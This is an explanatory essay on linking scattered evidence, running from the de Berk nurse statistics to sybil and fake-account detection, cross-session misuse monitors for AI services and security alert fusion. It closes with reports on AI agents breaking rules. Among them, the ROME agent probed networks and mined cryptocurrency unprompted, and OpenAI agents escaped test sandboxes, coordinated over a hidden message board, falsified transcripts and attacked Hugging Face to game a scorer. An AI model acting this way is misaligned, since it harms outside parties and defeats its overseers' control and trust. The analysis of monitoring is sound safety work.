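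The most famous evidence against de Berk was a probability calculated by Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court. As *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) explains, he had a table for each of three wards that counted shifts by whether an incident occurred and whether de Berk was on duty. He calculated the chance that a nurse who worked as many shifts as she did would be on duty for so many incidents if the incidents fell on shifts at random. On one ward, all eight incidents had occurred during her shifts. If she had worked one shift in seven there, for example, the chance of that would be about 1 in 5.8 million. Elffers multiplied the results from the three wards and got 1 in 342 million.

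He should not have multiplied them. Each result was a p-value, the probability of seeing at least so many incidents by chance. An average nurse might have a p-value of about one half on every ward. Multiplying would give her 1 in 8 after three wards and about 1 in 1,000 after ten, so she would look more suspicious with each ward she worked on. The standard method of combining three independent p-values gives about 1 in 1.6 million, not 1 in 342 million.

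Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* that Elffers also assumed every nurse was equally likely to experience an incident on a given shift. Green and colleagues give several reasons why this assumption is wrong. Death rates on some wards are highest in the morning, when full-time nurses do more of their shifts. A conscientious nurse checks patients more often and so is more likely to discover a death. De Berk had earned a reputation as an excellent nurse and was taking on harder tasks. At about the same time, the hospital began moving babies with genetic defects out of intensive care and onto her ward.

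Such differences between nurses can make a high count much more likely to arise by chance. Suppose that nurses experience an average of five incidents each over some period. If they all face the same risk, a given nurse has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of experiencing 14 or more. If their personal averages vary widely, with many nurses below five and a few far above it, the chance can be as high as 1 in 13. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) allowed for this kind of variation in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* and, using Elffers's data, put the chance of 14 incidents at 1 in 49.

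### How the incidents were chosen

The data were unreliable. Several medical experts classified certain incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because de Berk was present. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) adds that investigators counted incidents during her shifts and discarded other events during someone else's.

A few biased judgements are enough to create a pattern. Suppose that a ward has 20 ambiguous emergencies and that one nurse, who works a quarter of the shifts, is present at five of them, as we would expect. Reviewers who already suspect her call all five suspicious, but only three of the other fifteen. She has therefore been present at five of the eight suspicious events. If the reviewers had chosen the events fairly, the chance of her being present at five or more of the eight would be about 1 in 37.

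After correcting the model and the data, statisticians estimated that the probability of so many incidents occurring by chance could be as high as 1 in 25. Many nurses in any large hospital have had a run of bad luck that unlikely. Richard Gill worked on several of these analyses, including the Royal Statistical Society's report, so they are not fully independent. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and new medical evidence also contributed to de Berk's acquittal.

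Even a correct p-value would not have been the probability that de Berk was innocent, because it doesn't account for how rare murderous nurses are. If the prior odds that a nurse is a murderer are 1 to 5 million, and the deaths are a million times more probable if she is one than if she isn't, the odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of chance.

An American judge had faced a similar statistic in 1988. Jane Bolding, a nurse in Maryland, had been the main nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had been on duty for more than five in comparable periods. A government epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed that she was present but did not connect her with any criminal act. In de Berk's case, the court said that it had dropped the calculation from its verdict, but Gill and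 colleagues argue that it still relied on the intuition that so many incidents were very improbable. The other evidence included toxicology results for two patients and a diary entry about "a very great secret", but the toxicology was weak, and the diary seemed sinister mainly to people who already thought de Berk was a murderer.

Green and colleagues recommend withholding potentially biasing facts from some of the people who assess the evidence. For example, doctors could decide which deaths were suspicious without knowing who was on duty. They also say a cluster of deaths should prompt an open-minded search for further evidence, such as a motive or a lethal injection. If a careful search finds none, that counts in the suspect's favour. They urge investigators to look for other causes of the cluster too. In Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion after a cluster of newborn deaths, and nobody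 discovered until later that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. At an English hospital, a statistician worked out when deaths on a ward for newborns had increased, and a doctor recognised the date as the day the ward had changed its supplier of milk formula.

### When to believe a link

DNA can connect crimes without anyone judging which events look suspicious. The National Institute of Justice's *Serial Killer Connections Through Cold Cases* (2020) describes how Californian police had attributed a long series of rapes and murders in the 1970s and 1980s to at least two men. DNA helped show that one man was responsible, and in 2018 it led investigators to Joseph DeAngelo.

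But DNA can also produce a false link. After the fatal shooting of a police officer in the German city of Heilbronn in 2007, investigators found an unknown woman's DNA on the officer's car. The same DNA turned up at the scenes of about 40 crimes in Germany, Austria and France, including murders and burglaries. The press called the woman the "phantom of Heilbronn". In 2009 investigators realised that the DNA came from a worker who had handled the cotton swabs before the police used them. The manufacturer had sterilised the swabs, but sterilising kills bacteria without removing all DNA. The contamination was the same kind of error as the logging fault at the hypothetical company, and testing a batch of unused swabs could have revealed it years earlier.

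A link is much more reliable if investigators define the events before they have a suspect, find evidence that does not depend on the original suspicion, and test the best rival explanation. The cases differ greatly on these points:

| Proposed link | Events defined before the suspect? | Independent evidence? | Best rival explanation tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One killer of Vancouver's missing women | Largely | Witnesses' reports about Pickton, then belongings at his farm | Yes, by Rossmo in 1999 |
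| Shipman's excess deaths | Yes, by counting every certificate | Altered wills and medical records | Yes, against other local doctors |
| De Berk's incidents | No | Weak toxicology and an ambiguous diary | Not properly until after her conviction |
| The Heilbronn DNA | Yes | None, because every match came from a swab | Not until 2009 |

The Heilbronn case shows why defining the events fairly isn't enough. The police had not chosen the crime scenes to fit a suspect, and the laboratory results were accurate. But the forty matches all came from one supplier's swabs, which made them closer to one piece of evidence than to forty. The police lacked a second kind of evidence, such as the woman's fingerprint or a witness who had seen her.

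Deciding that a link is real requires these conditions, but investigating one requires much less, provided that the first steps do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Researchers could count a doctor's care-home patients without accusing anybody of murder. In Vancouver, Rossmo's 1998 proposal would have committed the police only to examining the cases together, but managers wanted something close to proof of murder first. In January 2000, Pickton told two RCMP officers that they could search his farm, but the RCMP never did.

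## Fake accounts and misuse split across many sessions

The Vancouver police knew that the women on their list were separate people, but the operators of an online service see only accounts, and thirty accounts may belong to thirty people or to one. Computer scientists call it a *sybil attack* when one actor poses as many, and call the fake accounts sybils. People create them to send spam, inflate someone's popularity or outvote honest users.

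Monitors of online services have one advantage over the police. Their detailed records of what every account did let them search for accounts that belong together before they suspect anyone in particular.

### Why nobody can rule out a sybil attack

The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur separated an entity, the person or machine that acts, from an identity, the name it goes by. A computer that knows the others on a network only through their messages sees their identities, not the entities behind them. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity is a separate entity, one entity can pass as several, except under conditions no large system could meet.

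Without an authority, two newcomers can show that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. Douceur found four problems with such tests:

- The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer. An attacker with 50 times its power can therefore pass as 50 members.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can use the same computer for each one, and there is no limit to the number of fakes.
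- If existing members can vouch for newcomers, a large enough group of fakes can vouch for any number of others.
- If a newcomer needs ten vouchers and the members do not coordinate their tests, even an attacker with the weakest computer can obtain one identity for every ten honest members, or 100 in a system of 1,000.

Some systems implicitly rely on an authority. A service that treats each internet address as a separate user depends on whoever hands out the addresses. *Identity Amortization* (2026) describes a newer approach called proof of personhood, which ties each identity to someone who turns up in person, for example at a "pseudonym party".

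Douceur's result is about stopping fake accounts from joining. Most large services let nearly anyone join, then look for fakes using whatever the accounts have in common.

### Scoring what two accounts share

Statisticians worked on a similar problem long before social networks existed. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, asked how to decide whether two records in different files describe the same person. For each trait, such as a surname, their method compares two probabilities:

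- *m* is the chance that the two records agree on the trait if they belong to one person.
- *u* is the chance that they agree if they belong to different people.

If the records agree on a trait, that trait adds log(m/u) to the score. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, as in the running totals for doctors. In base 2, each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

Agreement on a rare trait is much stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one. MoJ Analytical Services, part of Britain's Ministry of Justice, gives the example that two random people have the same sex about half the time but the same date of birth only about once in 10,000 times. If the records contain few errors, agreement on sex is worth about 1 point and agreement on date of birth about 13. The same applies within a single trait. Winkler points out in *Frequency-Based Matching in the Fellegi-Sunter Model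 of Record Linkage* that a shared rare surname distinguishes people better than a shared common one.

Suppose a service compares two accounts by browser and password-recovery phone number. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Trait | m | u | Points if they agree | Points if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.6 | −2.8 |
| Recovery phone number | 0.4 | 1 in a million | +18.6 | −0.7 |

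Two accounts that agree on both traits score 20.2 points, which means the agreement is 1.2 million times as probable if they have one owner as if they have two. The score alone is not conclusive because it leaves out the prior probability that the two accounts have the same owner.

A set of *n* accounts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The ten log entries in the hypothetical company make 45 pairs, but a million accounts make about 500 billion. If one person secretly controls 100 of the million accounts and everyone else has one, only 4,950 pairs share an owner. The prior odds for any one pair are therefore about 1 to 100 million, or −26.6 points. Adding 20.2 gives −6.4, so the two accounts have only about a 1.2% chance of sharing an owner.

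The 100 fakes form 4,950 guilty pairs, of which about 1,800 would agree on both traits. But so would about 150,000 innocent pairs, many of them relatives who share a phone. The problem grows with the service, because ten million accounts would form 100 times as many pairs, while the 100 fakes would still form only 4,950.

Suppose that the accounts share a third trait, having joined within the same hour, with an *m* of 0.5 and a *u* of 1 in 10,000. This adds 12.3 points and raises the probability to 98%, assuming that the traits are independent. But relatives who share a phone may well have signed up together one evening. If one in fifty such pairs did so, the ratio for this trait is 25 instead of 5,000, and the probability is only 23%. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) gives a similar example from ordinary records. Two different people with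 the same first name are more likely than usual to share a surname, because both names vary by ethnicity.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule sorts pairs into links, nonlinks and possible links, which someone must look at more closely. According to *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (Winkler, 2000), no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided at the same error rates, provided that the probabilities are correct. In Vancouver, Rossmo in effect proposed calling the disappearances a possible link, but his superiors treated the choice as yes or no.

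A service can estimate the prior here by counting, so the estimate does not depend on whether anybody finds the actor believable. The score works the same way whether the owner is a spammer, a government or a computer program. An access credential is a particularly useful trait because it is meant to be unique. In a 2026 incident, a credential match identified OpenAI's agents.

### Fakes with few friends

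Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008), in *SybilGuard*, looked at the ties between accounts instead of their traits. Anyone can create thousands of accounts, but it is much harder to persuade thousands of people to trust them. Yu and colleagues therefore expected the fakes to form a region of the network with many ties inside it and few "attack edges", or ties to honest users. In their method, one member decides whether to accept another as follows:

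1. Every account sets up a fixed random rule that tells a route which tie to leave by, depending on the tie it arrived by.
2. Both members send a route along each of their ties. The routes follow the fixed rules for a set number of steps, about 2,000 in a network of a million accounts.
3. The first member accepts the second if enough of the first member's routes cross a route from the second.

Routes from two honest members will very probably cross. A fake's route must first pass through an attack edge. Because the rules are fixed, all routes through the same edge then follow the same path. The method accepts at most one account for each step of that path, so one attack edge lets in at most 2,000 fakes, however many the attacker creates. Ten attack edges would let in at most 20,000, or 2% of a network of a million, which many systems can tolerate.

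Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, checked whether fake accounts on a real network cluster in this way. They studied about 660,000 fakes that Renren, then China's largest social network, had caught and banned. Between 70% and 80% had no tie to any other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 ties among themselves and 9.8 million to ordinary users. Every group had more ties to ordinary users than among its own members, so none met the condition that SybilGuard and similar methods need. If each of those 9.8 million ties can let in 2,000 fakes, SybilGuard's limit on accepted fakes is far larger than Renren's 120 million users.

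The few links between fake accounts seemed to be accidental. They appeared at random points in an account's history, whereas an owner building a cluster would probably have linked the fakes to each other first. The owners used software that found popular users to befriend, and some of those users were also fake.

Yu and colleagues' design partly answers this because it requires stronger ties than ordinary online friendships. A tie joins people, such as colleagues or relatives, who trust each other and agree on a password, for example by phone. The Renren study shows that a network of casual friendships violates the assumption, and most social networks have only casual friendships.

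Renren's fake accounts did stand out in other ways. Other users accepted only 26% of their friend requests, against 79% for ordinary accounts, and their friends were seldom friends with each other. A simple rule based on these differences caught 98.7% of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 real accounts. At that error rate, applying the rule once to all of Renren's users would flag about 600,000 real people, though Renren used a version that adjusted its thresholds.

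Renren's earlier methods had caught the 1,000 known fakes, so a rule based on those accounts may miss other kinds of fake. Because the new detector looked for accounts whose friends did not know each other, it was less likely to find any tight clusters that existed. This could have affected only about 100,000 of the fakes, since Renren had found the rest by older methods, but what those methods missed is unknown.

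### Accounts that act together

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, ignored friendships and compared what accounts did and when. Their system, SynchroTrap, ran at Facebook and Instagram. It has four main steps:

1. Record each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the network address the action came from or the account it followed.
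2. Count actions by two accounts as a match if they involve the same object and fall within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
3. Divide the number of matched actions by the total number of distinct actions. If one account followed ten people, another followed twelve, and eight of these actions match, the similarity is 8/14, or 57%.
4. Join similar accounts into clusters and flag any cluster above a certain size.

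Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, which makes about 180 million billion pairs of accounts to compare. SynchroTrap avoids most of this work by comparing only accounts that share an object. This also raises the tiny prior probability that a pair has one owner, since two accounts that follow the same obscure page at the same hour are much more likely to have one owner than two picked at random.

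In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample and judged that more than 99% of the flagged accounts were malicious. This is strong evidence that the links it found between accounts were real, but it doesn't show how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

Cao and colleagues assumed that attackers have limited money and time, but did not need to know who ran a campaign or what it was selling. Machines and labour cost money, and customers want their followers by a deadline, so an attacker tends to run many accounts from a few machines at about the same time. For example, 450 accounts that advertised diet pills on Facebook shared a handful of network addresses over a week, while 450 ordinary accounts used many addresses at scattered times. The assumption is reasonable for someone selling followers,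 but less so for an actor with plenty of machines and no deadline. According to Cao and colleagues, SynchroTrap would still limit how fast such an actor could do harm.

### Bots that passed as people

By 2017, Twitter had a new kind of automated account, the "social spambot". Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, found that Twitter, human judges and existing detection software all failed to recognise these accounts accurately. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) reports that people spot only 24% of recent sophisticated bots. According to that paper, the early bots had sparse profiles and few connections, while the new ones resemble human accounts more than they resemble other bots.

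This also weakens software that learns from human judgements. Researchers often train a classifier on accounts that people have labelled as real or fake. If the labellers recognise only 24% of the new bots, they will label the other 76% as real people. The classifier may then match the labels very closely but miss the same bots. The labellers believed bots were possible, but had an outdated idea of what they look like.

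Cresci and colleagues found that researchers were turning to collective behaviour because a well-made bot can look normal on its own but still behave too much like hundreds of others. *VASSL* (2019) reports an experiment in which labellers were significantly more accurate with a tool that displayed accounts together instead of one by one. This is the same gain from pooling that the ten analysts would have had, and the tool produced it without first changing what the labellers believed.

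### One user, many conversations

AI services have a similar problem when a user splits a forbidden task across several sessions. A session is a conversation or piece of work that usually starts with no memory of earlier ones. A safety filter that checks each session separately may receive only requests that look harmless, much as the analyst in Leeds saw only one odd login.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposed collecting the evidence for each user instead. Experts first list harmful projects and the components each one needs. After every session, a language model reads what the AI produced and marks which components it contains. Magnet adds these to a running inventory for the user, and flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of the components for any one project. It records what the user has obtained and ignores their stated reasons, because those are easy to invent.

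Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for each:

| Detector | Share of harmful cases found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

The last figure follows from the published scores. The second detector did nearly as well as Magnet, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all.

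The flags would be much less reliable in normal use, where harmful users are rare. Assuming half the test scenarios were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of them. At that rate, on a service where one user in 10,000 is assembling something harmful, only about one flag in 480 would be correct. The rate of false flags could be lower in practice, because some of the harmless test scenarios were failed attacks, which are harder to tell from harmful activity than ordinary conversations are. An operator can also require a fuller inventory before flagging anyone. Even so, a flag from such a system should prompt a closer look, like a signal from the doctors' mortality charts.

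Isak and Dressman acknowledge two limits of Magnet. It treats each user ID as one actor, which Douceur showed is unsafe without an identity authority. It also detects only the projects on the experts' list, so an actor doing something no expert has thought of could fill an inventory for years without completing any listed project.

### Adding up faint signals

A company's security team has to link different kinds of events as well as different accounts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested ways of doing this in November 2026, in a simulated company modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems. The simulated company had 200 staff and about 415,000 log events a day. In one experiment, Canale planted bundles of three faint anomalies, a few hours apart, in the activity of the same person or computer service. A bundle might combine an access outside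 working hours, a new device and an unusual amount of data read.

The most successful practical method keeps a risk score for each person, device or service, and raises it after every suspicious signal:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

The weight is the signal's score, reduced according to how often the rule behind it fires. Suppose three signals, each with a score of 0.5, arrive close together. If their rules fire twice a day, each signal has a weight of 0.42, and the combined risk is 0.80, enough to raise an alert. If their rules fire 100 times a day, each weight is 0.045, and the risk is only 0.13. As in the Fellegi-Sunter score, rarer signals count for more. But the risk is not a posterior probability, and Canale found it useful for ranking alerts but a poor estimate of the probability of an attack.

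| Method | Faint bundles found | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that each judge one event | 25% | Thousands |
| Fusion weighted by rarity | 70% | 30 |
| Comparison with each entity's normal behaviour | 87% | Hundreds |
| Fusion that also spreads risk to linked people and devices | 88% | Hundreds |

Fusion found nearly three times as many bundles as single rules, with a tiny fraction of the false alarms. The methods that found even more would produce more alerts than a small security team could handle. When Canale made risk scores decay more slowly, raising their half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 a day to 120, because harmless oddities accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. Canale suggests a separate detector for slow attacks.

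A program that nobody in the company has run before is a useful warning sign only while new programs are rare. When the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, fusion found 5% of the attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%.

The most relevant result for unfamiliar threats comes from ten types of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the detection rules. Fusion built on those rules found 97% of the attacks it had been tuned for and 30% of the new ones. Without fusion, the rules found 85% and 22%. Fusion helped in both cases, but it could not make up for signals that the rules did not produce.

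Canale also let language models decide which alerts to pass on to human analysts. Google's Gemini 4 dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that fusion had found. Fusion had already pooled the evidence, but the model still chose an innocent explanation. A better design sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model dismiss only the others. With that design, Gemini 4 missed no attacks in the first three simulations and four attacks in the next three.

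These are best-case figures. The simulation recorded nearly everything and kept reliable tables of who owned each device. It also contained about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. At one attack a month, 30 false alarms a day would mean 900 for each attack. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source and had no such tables, Canale's methods caught the testers playing the attackers only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

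### Where AI investigators lose the trail

After an alert, someone still has to find the rest of the attack. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, often over many steps. The researchers, who work for the security company Legion Security, hid 74 types of attack in the records of simulated companies, along with harmless events that looked suspicious, and gave each agent one alert to start from.

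Agents running mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since superseded, found 82% to 88% of the addresses and other identifiers connected with the attacks. But only 61% to 72% of the identifiers in their reports belonged to an attack. An investigator who acted on such a report would treat many innocent events as part of the attack.

Attacks that lasted several days were harder than attacks that lasted hours, though the difference was smaller than Amouyal and colleagues had expected. The agents reached 5 to 10 percentage points fewer of the conclusions that a competent investigator should reach. Two kinds of attack caused much bigger problems:

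- In a fraud that used legitimate-looking emails over several weeks to divert invoice payments, agents reached 38% to 75% of the expected conclusions. They noticed the first suspicious event but did not follow what happened later in other records.
- When an employee who was about to leave downloaded large amounts of data, agents reached 52% to 72%. The employee used a valid account and had permission to see the files, so only the amount or pattern was unusual.

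In both kinds of attack, each event looks normal on its own. The agents had an easier task than most of the monitors in earlier cases because they started from an alert that showed something was wrong and where to begin looking. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would notice a slow attack without an alert.

### Linking without a suspect

A monitor can use most of these methods before it has any theory about who is responsible. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version that groups accounts by any trace of behaviour they share, without training on examples of known offenders. A low prior for a particular kind of actor does no harm at this stage, because the method doesn't use that prior. If the hypothetical company had run such a program over its logs, the program might have grouped the ten entries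 even though every engineer thought an intruder was impossible.

Even after related accounts have been grouped, analysts can still dismiss misuse they don't believe is possible. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016) describes how LinkedIn first groups accounts that share characteristics, then scores each group as harmless or malicious. Scoring requires some idea of what a malicious group looks like. An analyst who can think of no explanation worth testing may just note that the cluster is odd, like Lindley's scientist with the prime-numbered places. Grouping still helps, because the analyst has to explain one large oddity and can no longer excuse ten small ones separately.

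The grouping stage also relies on assumptions, because somebody has to choose which traits to compare. SybilGuard assumes that fake accounts lack real friends, SynchroTrap assumes that attackers limit the machines and time they use, and Magnet assumes that a user keeps one account. These assumptions about how an actor behaves can be wrong even when the monitor does not presume who the actor is. The fake accounts on Renren did have real friends, but their friend requests still made them easy to catch. This suggests using several methods with different assumptions, though each one adds false alarms.

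### The privacy cost of pooling

Every method that links events needs records about people who have done nothing wrong. SynchroTrap compares the actions of ordinary Facebook users to find the few who act together. Magnet needs a model to examine the output of every session, and a file on each user that is kept for as long as the slowest misuse it is meant to catch takes. The file only has to list components, so it could contain much less than the conversations, but a list of what someone has asked an AI to make is still sensitive.

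Stronger identity checks would make sybil attacks harder and linking more reliable. But Yu and colleagues warned that requiring identity documents or payment could drive users away, and that people around the world might never agree on one authority to trust. The authority would also be a single target for attackers.

A monitor can sometimes collect less data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on company computers by reading technical information such as configuration files, but not the content of people's work. It checks which service a program contacts, what is installed and how it is configured, because an ordinary program that contacts a remote service and runs commands can behave exactly like an agent. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice instead of blocking the agent or reporting it in secret. In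 a small test with 12 artificial agents, it detected all of them in most runs and flagged none of the ordinary programs built to resemble them. However, it scanned only once an hour, and an agent that ran on and off showed up in about one scan in three.

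## AI agents missing from the list of suspects: ROME and Hugging Face

A security team that does not expect its own AI agent to break the rules will look for a fault or an intruder first. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reports doing this while training ROME, a programming agent.

The team was training ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens behavior that earned a reward. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to probe the internal network, others like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected badly configured network controls or a break-in.

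But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions responsible, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks did not require it.

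The recurrence was weaker evidence than the timing, because an intruder with a way in can come back at irregular times, and a misconfigured network stays misconfigured from one run to the next. The traffic coincided with the agent running code, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent was running code anyway. If there were ten separate bursts of traffic and the agent ran code a fifth of the time, an unrelated cause would match all ten about once in 10 million times. If it ran code four-fifths of the time, the chance would be about one in nine. The logs recorded the agent's own commands, so they showed what was sending the traffic regardless of how often the agent ran code, though bad configuration might still explain how the traffic got out.

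The team's first guesses were reasonable because faults and break-ins are common and it had never seen an agent do this. The hypothetical company should have suspected its logging system before an intruder for the same reason. The team also had the advantage of firewall rules that applied to all traffic, so the alarm went off without anyone having thought of the agent. And it held both the firewall's records and the agent's, so it could compare them without asking anyone else.

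### What OpenAI's monitors saw

OpenAI had more warnings than the ROME team and took longer to connect them. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in shared software that the sandboxes relied on. Some falsified small parts of their transcripts, the stored records of what they had read, written and done.

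The shared software was Artifactory, a store of program packages. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, using the store as a message board.

The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

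| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw | How they read it and what they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | An alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for ways in | They traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
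| 4–5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Artifactory failed under heavy use by agents, and somebody had gained an administrator's control of it | They took it offline and repaired it; the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI | A rebuilt Artifactory with the known flaws blocked | Staff restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents | It announced the intrusion and said it did not know which model was responsible |
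| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | An alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory | They linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test, but saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same credentials in both investigations, and an OpenAI hostname in Hugging Face's | They realised that they were probably investigating one incident |

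OpenAI announced its role the next day.

### A correct explanation that settled too little

The responders on 27 June correctly identified the source and recognised that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to move through the network. OpenAI does not explain why the responders thought the run could continue. One likely reason is that port sweeps are normal in a hacking test, so the evaluation seemed to explain the alert, much as a night shift seemed to explain the odd login in Leeds.

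But knowing that the evaluation had caused the sweep did not settle whether the agents were staying within the test. The sweep was weak evidence because agents might run one either to attack their assigned targets or to look for a way out. The messages were much stronger evidence because the test gave the agents no means of talking to each other, so any conversation between them showed that the isolation had already failed.

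On 5 July the responders found an unauthorised user and altered settings in Artifactory. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaws and reported the problem to the software's maker. This was a serious response to a compromised program, but it removed only particular flaws and left the agents just as good at finding new ones. Having seen the agents find one flaw, the responders had reason to think it more likely that the agents would find another, just as the hypothetical company should after an outside tester breaks in. The agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July.

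The delay since May in acting on an early sign may also have helped to make unauthorised communication more common, an effect with no parallel in the German navy's reviews or the SEC's examinations. The research model that drove the attack was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

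### Hugging Face's two suspects

Hugging Face had combined its evidence well. An AI system sorted its security alerts, and the company detected the intrusion by correlating several of them. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company grouped those events into one campaign without knowing who was behind it.

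Hugging Face also accepted that AI agents could do such a thing, and wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". It considered both a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a company's restrictions. Both imply a human attacker who had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Hugging Face did not list agents in a developer's own test that were pursuing something nobody had asked them to.

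Hugging Face did not believe that AI agents were incapable of such an attack, which is one of the three beliefs that can hide a threat. It overlooked the possibility that agents would attack without instructions, although it had noticed that the attacking system seemed to be built on software for security research. Thieves can use such software too, but it fits a laboratory's test somewhat better than a theft.

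OpenAI had far more evidence. Less than two weeks before the announcement, its staff had found that somebody had taken control of an internal system that the agents used, and the hacking test was running again on the weekend of the attack. Yet on 17 July it approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. Even if its staff had thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance that their own agents were responsible, it would have been worth spending a few hours searching their records for Hugging Face's name. Outside investigators later estimated that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the main message board concerned the attack. Searching the board would probably have shown whether the agents were responsible, but the leaders who had handled the outage had not known that the board existed.

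OpenAI's responders found the connection almost by accident. While following up the alert of 19 July, they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. Shared credentials, like shared traits among fake accounts, are strong evidence of a common source. They were not conclusive here, because the agents had collected some credentials from public web pages, where another attacker might also have found them. But Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory, and an unrelated attacker was unlikely to have left both.

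### About 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

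More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

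### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The May message boards, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's handling of the incident were out of scope. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's staff noticed or believed. The public evidence on that is mostly OpenAI's own account.

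Within that scope, they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and editing choices.

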